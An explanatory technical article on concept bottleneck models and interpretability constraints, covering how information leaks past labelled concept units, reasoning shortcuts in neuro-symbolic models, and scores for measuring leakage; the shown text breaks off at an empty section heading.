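# Do interpretability constraints on individual units keep a model's reasoning visible or move it elsewhere?

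## What constrained units are, and three ways computation can escape them

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird species, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains many units, and each unit is a number that the network computes from the numbers in the previous layer. Weights set how much each earlier number contributes, and training adjusts them to make the outputs match the correct answers. Nothing in this process gives a unit a meaning that a person could name. Some researchers therefore train or build networks in which each of certain units stands for one thing a person can understand, hoping that people can then read how the network reached its answer. This doesn't work if the information that determines the answer is carried elsewhere.

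Ordinary networks contain some readable units. Image classifiers, for instance, have units that respond to curves, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues noted in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that such clean units seem rare in large language models. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading them over overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a very small network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but it kept more than two when each was rarely active, with occasional interference between them.

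It is less certain that superposition explains polysemantic units in large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes this as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic units can arise even in networks with enough units to give every feature its own. But if the hypothesis is right, a network benefits from letting features share units, and a rule against sharing in one place still lets it benefit from sharing elsewhere.

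### Ways of constraining a unit

In the most direct method, people label each training example with the concepts it shows, and training pushes one unit to match each label. A second method adds a statistical penalty, for example on correlations between units, so that each unit varies separately. Concept whitening, a technique for image classifiers, combines the two methods. It removes correlations between a layer's units and rotates the layer so that chosen units respond most strongly to labelled examples of their assigned concepts.

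Other methods constrain how the network computes and let it learn its own concepts. One replaces the activation function, the fixed formula that turns a unit's summed input into its value. The softmax linear unit (SoLU), for example, makes strongly active units suppress weaker ones in the same layer. Another method forces most weights to zero, so that each unit draws on only a few others. Barez and colleagues call labelled concepts a semantic constraint and sparsity a structural one. Semantic constraints specify in advance what a unit should mean, but they cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought to list. With structural constraints, someone has to work out afterwards what each unit stands for.

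All of these differ from post-hoc methods, which try to explain a network after ordinary training. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts a design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the critical path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. This definition allows unreadable parts to affect the output too.

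### The concept bottleneck model

The standard design for labelled concepts comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts, a concept encoder, *g*, and a label predictor, *f*. The encoder takes the input *x* and computes one value for each named concept. The predictor computes the answer from those values alone, so the whole model is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Suppose the concepts are wing colour and size. For one photograph, the encoder outputs black wings and medium size, and the predictor outputs "blackbird". If the encoder had output large size instead, the predictor might have output "crow".

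Koh and colleagues built the real version from 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes for wing colour, beak shape and the like. (They also graded arthritis in knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs.) Their method takes an existing network, resizes one layer to have exactly as many units as there are concepts, and adds a loss, a measure of error that training reduces, for each concept. They compared three ways of training the two parts:

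- The independent scheme trains the encoder to predict the concepts and, separately, trains the predictor on the true concept values. The two meet only when the model goes into use.
- The sequential scheme trains the encoder first, freezes it, and then trains the predictor on the encoder's outputs, mistakes included.
- The joint scheme trains both at once on a weighted sum, (loss on the answer) + λ × (loss on the concepts). A small λ lets the encoder bend its concept values towards whatever helps the answer.

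As a control, they trained a standard model with the same layers but no concept loss, which is equivalent to letting λ go to zero. They then tested how well this model still represented the concepts by fitting a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts each concept from the network's internal values.

| Model | What the label predictor learns from | Error on species | Error on concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
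| Independent | True concept values | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | Outputs of a finished encoder | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint (λ = 0.01) | Outputs of an encoder still in training | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard | A layer with no assigned concepts | 17.5% | 9.3% (by probe) |

The concept loss makes the concepts much easier to read from the constrained layer than from the standard network. However, joint training cuts the species error by more than four percentage points compared with sequential training, while the concept error hardly changes. Slightly better concepts may account for part of that gain, but the encoder may also have learned to pass on information besides the concepts.

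A CBM also allows interventions. A user who sees that the encoder has mistaken the bird's size can correct that value and rerun the predictor. Under the independent scheme, the predictor trained on true concept labels of 0 or 1, so the user can enter either value directly. In the bird models with sequential or joint training, the predictor reads an unbounded score for each concept, and no fixed score marks a concept as present. Koh and colleagues therefore set the score to the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for a concept that is present, and to the 5th for one that is absent. They changed related attributes together, so one correction set all the attributes for wing colour.

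Interventions reduced errors on both tasks, but only when the units tracked their concepts. In an x-ray model with λ set very low, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse. Replacing a score under the percentile rule also removes any other information the old score contained, so a change in the answer may not come from the concept alone.

### Faithful explanations, accurate concepts and ablation

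An explanation is faithful if it describes what causes the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. For example, a researcher may name a unit "black wings" because the photographs that activate it most strongly all show black wings. The name is plausible, but the researcher doesn't yet know what the rest of the network does with the unit. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs the same tests as any explanation made after the fact. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a simplified account of a complicated process always loses something.

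A model can predict concepts accurately without using those predictions to reach its answer. Koh and colleagues trained another bird model that predicts the concepts as a side task, from the same internal layer that it uses to predict the species. It had the lowest species error of all their models, 16.2%. Overwriting its concept predictions cannot change its answer, because the model does not use them to predict the species. Its wing colour predictions could be perfect and still not explain its choice of species. This is why Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, treats interventions as the practical test of whether a model uses its concepts. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead use "faithful" for concept predictions that match the true concepts, which is accuracy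 in the sense used here.

In networks without labelled concepts, there is often no "true value" to type in, so researchers use ablation, which removes a unit's contribution and records how the output changes. Zero ablation fixes the unit at zero, which is not always neutral. If a unit gives the probability of black wings, zero means the wings are definitely not black. If it holds an unbounded score of the kind described above, zero means a probability of one half. Mean ablation fixes the unit at its average over many inputs, which removes only the differences between one photograph and the next.

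A drop in performance after ablating a unit is evidence that the network needed it. If performance doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that many behaviours run along several redundant pathways, so another part of the network may compensate.

### Three escape routes

**Inside a unit's value.** Blackbirds and starlings both have dark wings and are of middling size, so wing colour and size cannot separate them. But if the "black wings" unit holds a continuous number, the encoder can output 0.97 for blackbirds and 0.91 for starlings. Both values mean "yes", but the predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that the unit contains information beyond the true value of its concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace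 it to the training objective, which rewards a unit for containing everything about its concept but never penalises it for containing more.

Leakage can occur even when the concept encoder isn't trained on the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a sequential CBM to classify the rest as odd or even. Its only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". Both are false for every remaining image, so a model given the true concept values could only guess, with 50% accuracy, but this one scored 69%. The probability its encoder gave for "four" depended on how far an image lay from the boundary between fours and everything else, and that distance carries a good deal of information about which digit the image shows.

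**Computation can escape into the joint pattern of several units.** Rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 closes most of the first route, but the units together can still carry more information than any one of them alone. Eight yes-or-no values have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 species its own code. Mahinpei and colleagues tested the idea with meaningless concepts, each recording only which side of a random dividing line through the data an image fell on. On an odd-or-even task with four kinds of digit, one such rounded concept gave 55.8% accuracy, ten gave 73.3% and a hundred gave 78.3%. The hundred concepts reached 92.4% when left unrounded, so rounding reduced the leakage a great deal but did not eliminate it. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also describes leakage that persists in weaker form after rounding.

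Schmalwasser and colleagues proved that a bottleneck with continuous values can leave a network's computation unrestricted. If the network's internal values lie in a flat subspace, and the bottleneck contains at least as many random mixtures of them as the subspace has dimensions, a suitable predictor can reconstruct the original values exactly and proceed as if there were no bottleneck. The proof assumes idealised conditions, but it shows that high accuracy is not evidence that a predictor relies on what its concepts mean.

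A subtler version is possible with the bird data, because Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy annotations by giving every bird of a species the same 112 attribute values. A network could recognise the species first and then fill in the attributes that belong to it. Each concept would be correct and interventions would work, but the network would have made its decision before the concept layer. The training loss does not prevent this, although their experiments do not show that it happened.

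The third route goes around the units through a side channel, a path from input to output that carries no interpretability constraint. Designers usually add one on purpose, because a model is less accurate when its concept set lacks something the answer depends on. A bird model might have its wing and size units plus a few unconstrained units that can hold any information. Koh and colleagues noted early that a user who corrects the wing colour cannot correct any information about the wings that passes through the side channel.

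Adding a free unit also does not reliably stop the labelled units from carrying information beyond their own concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, labelled two of them and left one free unit for the third. The free unit did not consistently learn the missing concept. The labelled units still carried some information about it, scoring just under 0.7 as predictors of the missing concept, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

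### Moved computation and hidden computation

Saying that the constraint has moved all of this computation elsewhere is a stronger claim than saying that the units hide something, and it needs different evidence.

A model has hidden computation if its answer depends on something the named concepts leave out. The digit experiment shows this without comparing the model to another network, because the true concepts could not have produced 69% accuracy. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also tests a model on its own, retraining it after shuffling the concept labels among the images so that the labels no longer carry information about them. If predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% on a set of ten object types. Any accuracy above that comes from some other source of information.

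A computation has relocated if it affects the decision from somewhere the constraint does not reach and would have run in the constrained units without the constraint. Testing the second condition requires a model trained without the constraint but with the same data and architecture. Researchers then have to find the computation in both models, by ablation or a similar method, and repeat the training several times, because two runs with the same setup can arrange their units differently. Comparing accuracy is not enough, since two models can give the same answers by different means.

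The comparison can also show that a computation has shrunk. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, matching each species to one type of scene during training, then shuffled the scenes for the test. The standard model misidentified the species 62.7% of the time and the joint CBM 48.2%. They concluded that the bottleneck models relied less on the background. This suggests the constraint weakened a shortcut rather than moving it elsewhere.

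Computation can be hidden without having moved, and it can also move while staying visible. A CBM's wing-colour unit may encode background cues that an unconstrained network would have mixed into the same layer anyway. The unit's label is then misleading, but the computation hasn't moved. In the opposite case, a designer may add a side channel, find that it has taken over work from the constrained layer, and publish the channel's share of every decision.

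## Theory: what a constraint on a unit can and cannot guarantee

The concept loss in a CBM does not penalise a unit for containing extra information. In the statistical terms Almudévar and colleagues use, training makes a unit sufficient for its concept, so the concept can be recovered from the unit's value, but does not make it minimal. A minimal unit's value would reveal nothing else. In the worst case, a "black wings" unit could encode the whole photograph and still meet the training objective. If its value had enough decimal places, the first digit could indicate whether the wings are black and the rest could encode the pixels.

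### The missing condition

Defining a minimal unit precisely requires a measure of information. The mutual information of two quantities, I(A; B), is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, and it is zero only when the quantities are independent. Conditional mutual information, I(A; B | C), is the average amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B when C is already known.

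Let X be the input, Y the answer, Cⱼ the true value of concept j, and Zⱼ the value of its unit. The concept loss pushes I(Zⱼ; Cⱼ) up. What it leaves out is the condition

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0.

Someone who already knows that the bird has black wings then learns nothing more about the photograph from the unit, because every photograph of a black-winged bird produces the same value (or the same spread of values, if the network adds random noise). Almudévar and colleagues turn this condition into a penalty in a design they call Minimal CBMs. They also argue that interventions depend on this condition, because no single number stands for "black wings" if black-winged birds produce many values.

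The condition is strict enough to exclude encoders that few users would object to. For example, an encoder that was never trained on the final task might output a well-calibrated probability, 0.99 for a sharp photograph and 0.7 for a blurred one. It fails the test because its unit's value indicates how blurred the photograph is.

Applying the condition to each unit separately is enough when the encoder is deterministic, because each unit is then a function of its own concept, so the whole layer is a function of the concepts. It isn't always enough when the encoder uses randomness. For example, one unit could output a coin flip and another could output the same flip, reversed whenever the bird is a starling. Neither unit alone carries any information about the species, but comparing the two shows whether the bird is a starling.

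### Leakage and completeness

Most definitions of leakage are narrower than a failure of minimality. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds:

- Task leakage means that a unit says more about the answer than its true concept does: I(Zⱼ; Y) > I(Cⱼ; Y).
- Inter-concept leakage means that two units say more about each other than their true concepts do: I(Zᵢ; Zⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

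Both definitions compare the units with the true concepts because some shared information is legitimate. The grade of a tumour (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) is correlated with its stage (how far the cancer has spread), so a good "grade" unit will carry some information about stage. It leaks if it carries more information about stage than the true grade does. Doctors define and use the two separately, and a unit that mixes them could mislead doctors when they choose a treatment.

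*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder definition of leakage: the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. The digit model that scored 69% where true concepts allow 50% therefore leaks 19 percentage points. This measure is easy to apply when the best possible score is known, but it misses any leak that adds no accuracy, so if the true concepts already allow 100%, the measured leakage is zero whatever the units contain.

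Whether a leak helps the model depends on whether the concepts are complete, which means that they contain everything the input says about the answer. With C standing for all the concepts together, the condition is

I(Y; X | C) = 0.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, use nearly the same condition to say when a person can explain an answer from the concepts and ignore the rest of the input. They state it for one input feature at a time. The version for the whole input is stronger, because two pixels can be informative together even when neither is informative alone.

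Completeness is a property of the concepts and the task, so it cannot by itself guarantee that a trained model won't leak. When the concept set is incomplete, leakage can improve the answers by supplying the missing information. A complete set removes this benefit only if the label predictor can compute the right function of the concepts. Parisini and colleagues list a predictor that is too simple among the causes of leakage. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A predictor that adds up the two units and compares the total with a threshold cannot compute this from zeros and ones, since the total for "yes" (1) lies between the two totals for "no" (0 and 2). Now let the encoder output 0.6 for each concept when both are present, 0.1 for each when neither is, and 0.9 for the present one and 0.4 for the absent one otherwise. Each value still rounds to the correct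 zero or one, but the extra information leaked through the exact values makes the totals 1.2, 0.2 and 1.3, so a threshold of 1.25 gives the right answer every time.

### A leak of exactly one bit

An even smaller case shows how a leak can survive a penalty. Let C and N be independent fair coin flips, both visible in the input. C is the only labelled concept, and the answer is Y = N, so the true concept says nothing about the answer. Suppose the encoder produces these values:

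| C | N (= the answer Y) | Unit's output | Output rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Rounding the unit's output recovers C every time, so concept accuracy is 100%. But a label predictor that predicts 1 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.3, and 0 for outputs of 0.7 and 0.1, gets Y right every time. The unit therefore carries one bit of information about Y, even though C carries none. The predictor must be nonlinear, because the correct predictions alternate as the output rises, and a single threshold gets at most three of the four cases right.

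In joint training, λ is the weight on the concept loss. The usual loss for yes-or-no predictions is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, measured in nats. A unit that outputs exactly 1 or 0 for C has no concept loss, but the predictor can then do no better than chance, which gives a task loss of 0.693 nats (one bit). The leaking unit gives the true concept value a probability of 0.9 in half the cases and 0.7 in the other half, so its average concept loss is 0.231, but the task loss can fall to zero. The leak therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ is below 3.0, because 0.231 × λ is then less than 0.693.

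A heavier weight rules out this particular leak, but not a fainter one:

| Outputs when C = 1 | Outputs when C = 0 | Concept loss (nats) | Leak pays for λ up to about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.231 | 3 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.0151 | 46 |
| 0.999 and 0.998 | 0.002 and 0.001 | 0.0015 | 460 |

However large λ is, a small enough gap still lowers the total loss. A finite penalty therefore shrinks the signal without removing it, if the predictor can detect fine differences. Random noise larger than the gap would hide the signal, and a predictor that can only change its output gradually could not use it. The calculation describes only which solutions have the lowest loss, so training by small steps may also fail to find a leak that would lower it.

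The predictor can read a fine difference more easily when it receives unbounded scores instead of probabilities, as in the jointly trained bird models. Scores of 8 and 12 correspond to probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.99999. Using ±8 and ±12 in the example adds only about 0.00017 nats to the concept loss, so leaking lowers the total training loss up to a concept weight of roughly 4,000, and the predictor only has to distinguish 8 from 12. Parisini and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Increasing the concept weight reduced leakage only to a minimum above zero, and that minimum was higher for models that pass on unbounded scores than for those that pass on probabilities.

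Continuous values do not cause leakage by themselves. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) illustrates this with a model that must tell cats from dogs using only "tail" and "fur". If the units depend only on tail and fur, giving them finer-grained values will not separate the animals. The paper proves that leakage is zero whenever the units are minimal, meaning that they carry no information about factors outside the concept set. It also claims the converse, but that does not follow. A unit may carry information about the camera angle when the angle has no bearing on the answer, in which case the unit is not minimal but leaks nothing about the task. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that even some task leakage is benign.

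### What rounding closes and what it leaves open

Hard concepts are binary, so they cannot encode information in small differences between values. A set of *k* binary units has at most 2^*k* patterns, so it can carry at most *k* bits. In the coin-flip example, rounding leaves the predictor with only C and an accuracy of 50%.

Almudévar and colleagues found the same effect in larger models. They compared ordinary CBMs with two variants that pass only binary concepts to the label predictor. On two sets of images, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that carried little information about it. Ordinary CBMs were right 99.9% and 100% of the time, and the binary variants only about 24% and 30%. Most of the shape information in the ordinary CBMs must have come through something other than the true concept values. On the bird photographs, with 12 of the 27 attribute groups as concepts,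 the difference was small, with the ordinary CBM at 77.6% and the binary variants at 75.5% and 73.5%.

The limit of *k* bits is a weak constraint in a model with many concepts. In the bird model, for example, eight of the 112 units would be enough to encode the species. The extra capacity does no harm if the encoder reports every concept correctly, because the layer then contains only the true concepts. But if the encoder makes mistakes, the pattern of its errors can carry additional information.

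Suppose two of the 112 concepts always agree, such as "black left wing" and "black right wing". An encoder trained on the final task could report the right wing incorrectly whenever some hidden bit N equals 1. The predictor could then recover N from whether the two wings match. If N equals 1 in half of the photographs, this adds one wrong value out of 112 in each of those, which raises the overall error rate by about 0.45 percentage points. Koh and colleagues' models already got about 3% of concept values wrong, so the increase would be hard to notice in average concept accuracy.

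Whether this channel is closed depends on the training scheme. Parisini and colleagues treat hard CBMs as free of leakage by definition, but they use the term only for models that combine rounding with independent training. In those models, the encoder isn't trained on the task, so training doesn't shape its mistakes to carry information about the answer. The predictor is trained on true concept values, in which the wings always match, so it can't learn to use a mismatch. In sequential training, the encoder isn't trained on the task either, but its mistakes can still happen to correlate with the answer. If it misses black wings mainly on starlings, a predictor trained on its outputs can learn to associate that mistake with starlings.

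### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Everything so far assumes that people have labelled the concepts. Because labels are expensive, neuro-symbolic models use a known rule instead. A neural network turns the input into concept values, a fixed logical rule turns those values into an answer, and the network is trained only on whether the answer is correct. Researchers hope the rule will force each unit to represent the concept it is named after.

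Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, explain why a unit often doesn't represent the concept it is named after. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network whose "red light" unit also switches on for pedestrians still makes the right decision on every training example, even if the data contain every combination of lights and pedestrians. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which the model reaches right answers through concepts that don't match their names.

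The mistake becomes visible when someone uses the concepts for anything else. If an ambulance reuses the network with a rule that lets it cross red lights in an emergency, it will also drive on when there are people in the road. An intervention can fail too. If the network reports "red light" at a crossing with only a pedestrian, a user who corrects that value changes the answer from "stop" to "go".

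Marconato and colleagues count the shortcuts for a given task. Let *g* be a combination of true concept values, β the rule that turns concepts into an answer, and α the mapping from the true values to the values the network reports. The network fits the data perfectly if β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every combination that occurs in training. The intended solution is α(*g*) = *g*, and every other α that meets this condition is a shortcut.

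Suppose a network reports three bits, and the answer is whether an odd number of them are 1. Four of the eight possible combinations give each answer, so for each true combination the network can report any of four and still get the answer right. That gives 4⁸ = 65,536 perfect solutions, and all but one are shortcuts that misreport some bits. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model on this task with all eight combinations in the data, and kept 30 well-fitting models of each kind. Every one had learned a shortcut. When they changed the models so that each reported bit depended only on its own true bit, none learned a shortcut. If the same small network handles all three bits, the reason is that the only alternative that keeps 0 and 1 distinct is to flip every bit, and flipping three bits changes the answer.

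Some rules fix the meaning of the concepts. For example, a network that reads two handwritten digits separately, in the same way, and learns only from their sum must read a zero as 0, because two zeros add up to 0. It must then read a one as 1, because zero and one add up to 1, and so on up to nine. This argument works only if the training data includes those pairs. When the training data had only three pairs of digits, models trained on the sum alone got almost no concepts right, while models trained on both the sum and the product scored above 98 out of 100 on concept quality.

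Outside such toy tasks, shortcuts are harder to exclude. Marconato and colleagues also trained a model on real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and a rule for which manoeuvres are safe. Without concept labels, it scored 71 out of 100 on the answers and 39 on the concepts. With labels, it scored 68 on the answers and 61 on the concepts. Someone comparing only the answer scores would therefore have chosen the model with the poorer concepts.

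A later overview, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, sets out the assumptions behind this theory:

- The concept set is complete.
- The input settles the true value of every concept.
- Each combination of concepts has exactly one right answer.
- The network can learn any mapping from inputs to concepts.
- Training reaches the best possible fit, with unlimited data if necessary.

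Even under these favourable conditions, shortcuts remain whenever different combinations of concepts lead to the same answer. The first assumption also separates this theory from the coin-flip example, in which the concept carried no information about the answer. When concepts are incomplete, training rewards a model for packing extra information into its units. Shortcuts can arise without this reward, and they can leave a unit with too little information as well as too much. For example, a model that has to determine whether the sum of two digits is odd can encode only whether each digit is odd and discard the digits themselves.

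### What concept labels guarantee

Labelling every concept is the most direct remedy. Marconato and colleagues proved in a 2023 paper that if the labels cover every possible combination of concept values, and the input determines those values, then only the intended mapping minimises the concept loss. For a CBM, this is the strongest guarantee available that a unit represents the concept it is named after.

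The bird data meet neither condition. Each of the 200 species has one fixed list of 112 attributes, so training covers at most 200 of the 2¹¹² possible combinations. If black wings and a black tail always occur together in those lists, the "black tail" unit can respond to the wings without making a mistake. When a photograph does not show the bird's belly, the network can only infer the belly's colour from the rest of the bird, perhaps by first recognising the species.

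Even perfect concept units do not determine what the label predictor does with them. A neuro-symbolic model is given the rule that maps concepts to labels, but a CBM has to learn it. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show that learning the rule leaves much more room for error. When the task is to tell whether a sum of digits, each from 0 to 4, is odd or even, a fixed rule allows 64 shortcuts and a learned rule allows about 100,000. On the full version, with digits from 0 to 9, models that learned the rule without concept labels scored at least 0.90 out of 1 on the answers, but none reached 0.5 on the concepts.

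Bortolotti and colleagues then tested the effect of labels. They trained a CBM on pairs of digits that were both odd, both even, or odd followed by even, and tested it on pairs that were even followed by odd. One wrong solution subtracts the second digit's parity (1 for odd, 0 for even) from the first's. It is right on every training pair but gives −1 on the test pairs.

| What the model received besides the answers | Score on familiar kinds of pair | Score on even-then-odd pairs |
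|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All concept labels, plus training of the predictor on true concepts | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The concept labels helped, but the predictor still learned a rule that mostly failed on the new pairs. Training the predictor on true concept values fixed the problem.

Bortolotti and colleagues also prove a positive result that needs no concept labels. If a task has no shortcut in which both the mapping and the rule are deterministic, then every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended concepts and rule, up to a renaming of the concepts and their values. The proof assumes a complete concept set, inputs that determine the concepts, and a predictor that never becomes more confident when probability is spread over two combinations of concepts that imply different answers. Finding a task that qualifies is the hard part.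 Adding two digits qualifies, but deciding only whether their sum is odd does not.

All of these guarantees cover only the values in the concept layer and the rule applied to them, not how the encoder computes those values. If the attributes identify the species, an encoder that recognises the species first and then fills in the attributes can still have minimal units, a complete concept set and no shortcuts by these definitions. To distinguish it from an encoder that looks at the wings, researchers would need either a way to trace the encoder's computation or photographs in which species and wing colour disagree, such as a blackbird edited to have white wings.

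## Measuring leakage in concept bottleneck models

Joint training made Koh and colleagues' bird model more accurate without making its concepts much better. In 2021, two research groups looked for the source of the extra accuracy.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used the knee x-rays again to train models with only one concept unit. A single clinical finding is a poor guide to how severe a patient's arthritis is, so a model that relies on one finding alone should grade x-rays badly. The researchers trained a model for each of the ten findings under each of the three training schemes, and compared the models with a label predictor that received the finding's true value. The table gives the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical difference between the predicted and recorded grades.

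| Model | Average error with one concept | Range over the ten concepts | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor with true concept values | 0.69 | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

Going from ten concepts to one raised the joint model's error by only 0.05, compared with 0.53 for predictions from the true values. The joint model's single unit must have carried much more information about the grade than the finding it was named for. The independent models did about as badly as predictions from the true values, as expected. The sequential models did slightly better than those predictions on nine of the ten findings, so a little extra information may get through even without joint training.

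Checking whether a model beats the true concepts can miss leakage, as the last column shows. With all ten findings, the true values gave a far lower error than any of the trained models, so the joint model could have been leaking there too without beating them.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a given value, to examine which parts of a photograph the bird models' concept units respond to. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. Independent models showed the same pattern as joint ones, so pressure from the species task cannot be the whole cause. The maps are consistent with a network that recognises the species first and then fills in its attributes, but they are weak evidence because Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods don't suit concept units.

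### Three safeguards that failed

Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with odd and even digits had already ruled out one simple remedy, training the encoder before it sees the task. They traced the leakage to the first principal component of the images, the direction along which the images vary most. The "four" unit correlated with that component at −0.72 and the "five" unit at −0.67. The component alone is enough to classify the digits as odd or even with 86% accuracy.

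A free unit for the missing concept did not stop the leakage either. The same task, which has three independent yes-or-no concepts, shows how large the leakage was. Each concept records whether a different hidden number is positive, and the answer is "yes" if at least two of the three are. The score is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A predictor given only two of the concepts can determine the answer when they agree, but has to guess when they differ. Half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases are uncertain in this way, so in a quarter of all pairs both cases are uncertain and the predictor has to guess which ranks higher. Its best possible AUC is therefore 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. A network that received the true values of two concepts scored exactly that. A joint CBM with units for the same two concepts scored 0.999.

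Each of those two units predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. In models with a free unit, that unit's AUC for the missing concept averaged 0.4 and varied by 0.4 between runs. When all three concepts had a labelled unit, each unit still predicted the other two concepts with an AUC above 0.6, although the concepts are independent in the data and the labelled set was already complete.

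The last safeguard was concept whitening, which removes correlations between units. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a whitened network to decide whether a digit is less than four, with labels for "is a one" and "is a two" but not for "is a three". The network met all the purity criteria that the inventors of whitening had proposed, but any of the three concepts could still be predicted from any of the units examined. Correlation measures only linear relationships. If one unit holds a number spread evenly around zero and another holds its square, the two are uncorrelated, even though the first determines the second. The purity criteria also used only one summary number per concept, while the label predictor used the many numbers it summarized.

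### Scoring the information in a unit

These experiments required tasks where the researchers knew how well the true concepts could predict the target. Parisini and colleagues instead defined scores for their two kinds of leakage, which anyone with concept labels can compute. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* also describes leakage in terms of information theory.

The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures task leakage:

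CTLⱼ = max(0, [I(Zⱼ; Y) − I(Cⱼ; Y)] / H(Y)).

H(Y) is the entropy of the answer, meaning the uncertainty about it before the concepts are known. Dividing by H(Y) keeps the score between 0 and 1. A negative difference counts as zero, because a unit that reveals less about the answer than its concept does is poorly trained rather than leaky. A model's CTL is the average score over its concepts.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for each pair of units:

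ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Zᵢ; Zⱼ)/√(H(Zᵢ)H(Zⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

In the coin-flip example, I(C; Y) is 0, while I(Z; Y) and H(Y) are both one bit, so the CTL is 1, the highest possible value. Concept accuracy in that example is 100%, so it does not reveal the leakage.

Parisini and colleagues found the same behavior in trained models. Two CBMs classified images of simple 3D shapes, one trained with a concept weight λ of 0.1 and the other with 0.01. Both had concept and task accuracies of 1.000. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first model's accuracy did not drop, but the second's fell by 67 percentage points. The second model's predictor had learned to use concept values that differed from the ones a person would enter.

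They checked the scores against this kind of loss. For each model, they took the accuracy of a predictor trained on true concepts and subtracted the model's accuracy after a user corrected every concept. A score that measures leakage well should rise with this gap.

| Score | Correlation with the gap, over six synthetic datasets | Datasets with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | 0.54 to 0.84 | 5 |
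| ICL | 0.48 to 0.86 | 4 |
| Oracle impurity score (older) | 0.27 to 0.82 | 3 |

Computing the oracle impurity score requires training extra networks to predict each concept from the units of other concepts. The score was well above zero for hard CBMs with independent training, which should have no leakage, whereas the new scores, CTL and ICL, stayed close to zero. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage, as measured by the new scores, in eight of nine comparisons, and using a label predictor too simple for the task increased it in seven of nine.

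The scores are calculated from one or two units at a time, so they miss information that appears only in larger combinations of units, and sometimes even information in a pair. For example, the encoder that writes a coin flip into two units, and reverses one of them for starlings, has a CTL and an ICL of zero if half the birds are starlings.

The scores also compare how much information there is, not what it is about. A unit can score zero if it has lost some information about its own concept and gained the same amount from the background. Neither formula includes the label predictor, so the scores measure the information in the units but not whether the model uses it.

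### A near-zero score from a bypassed bottleneck

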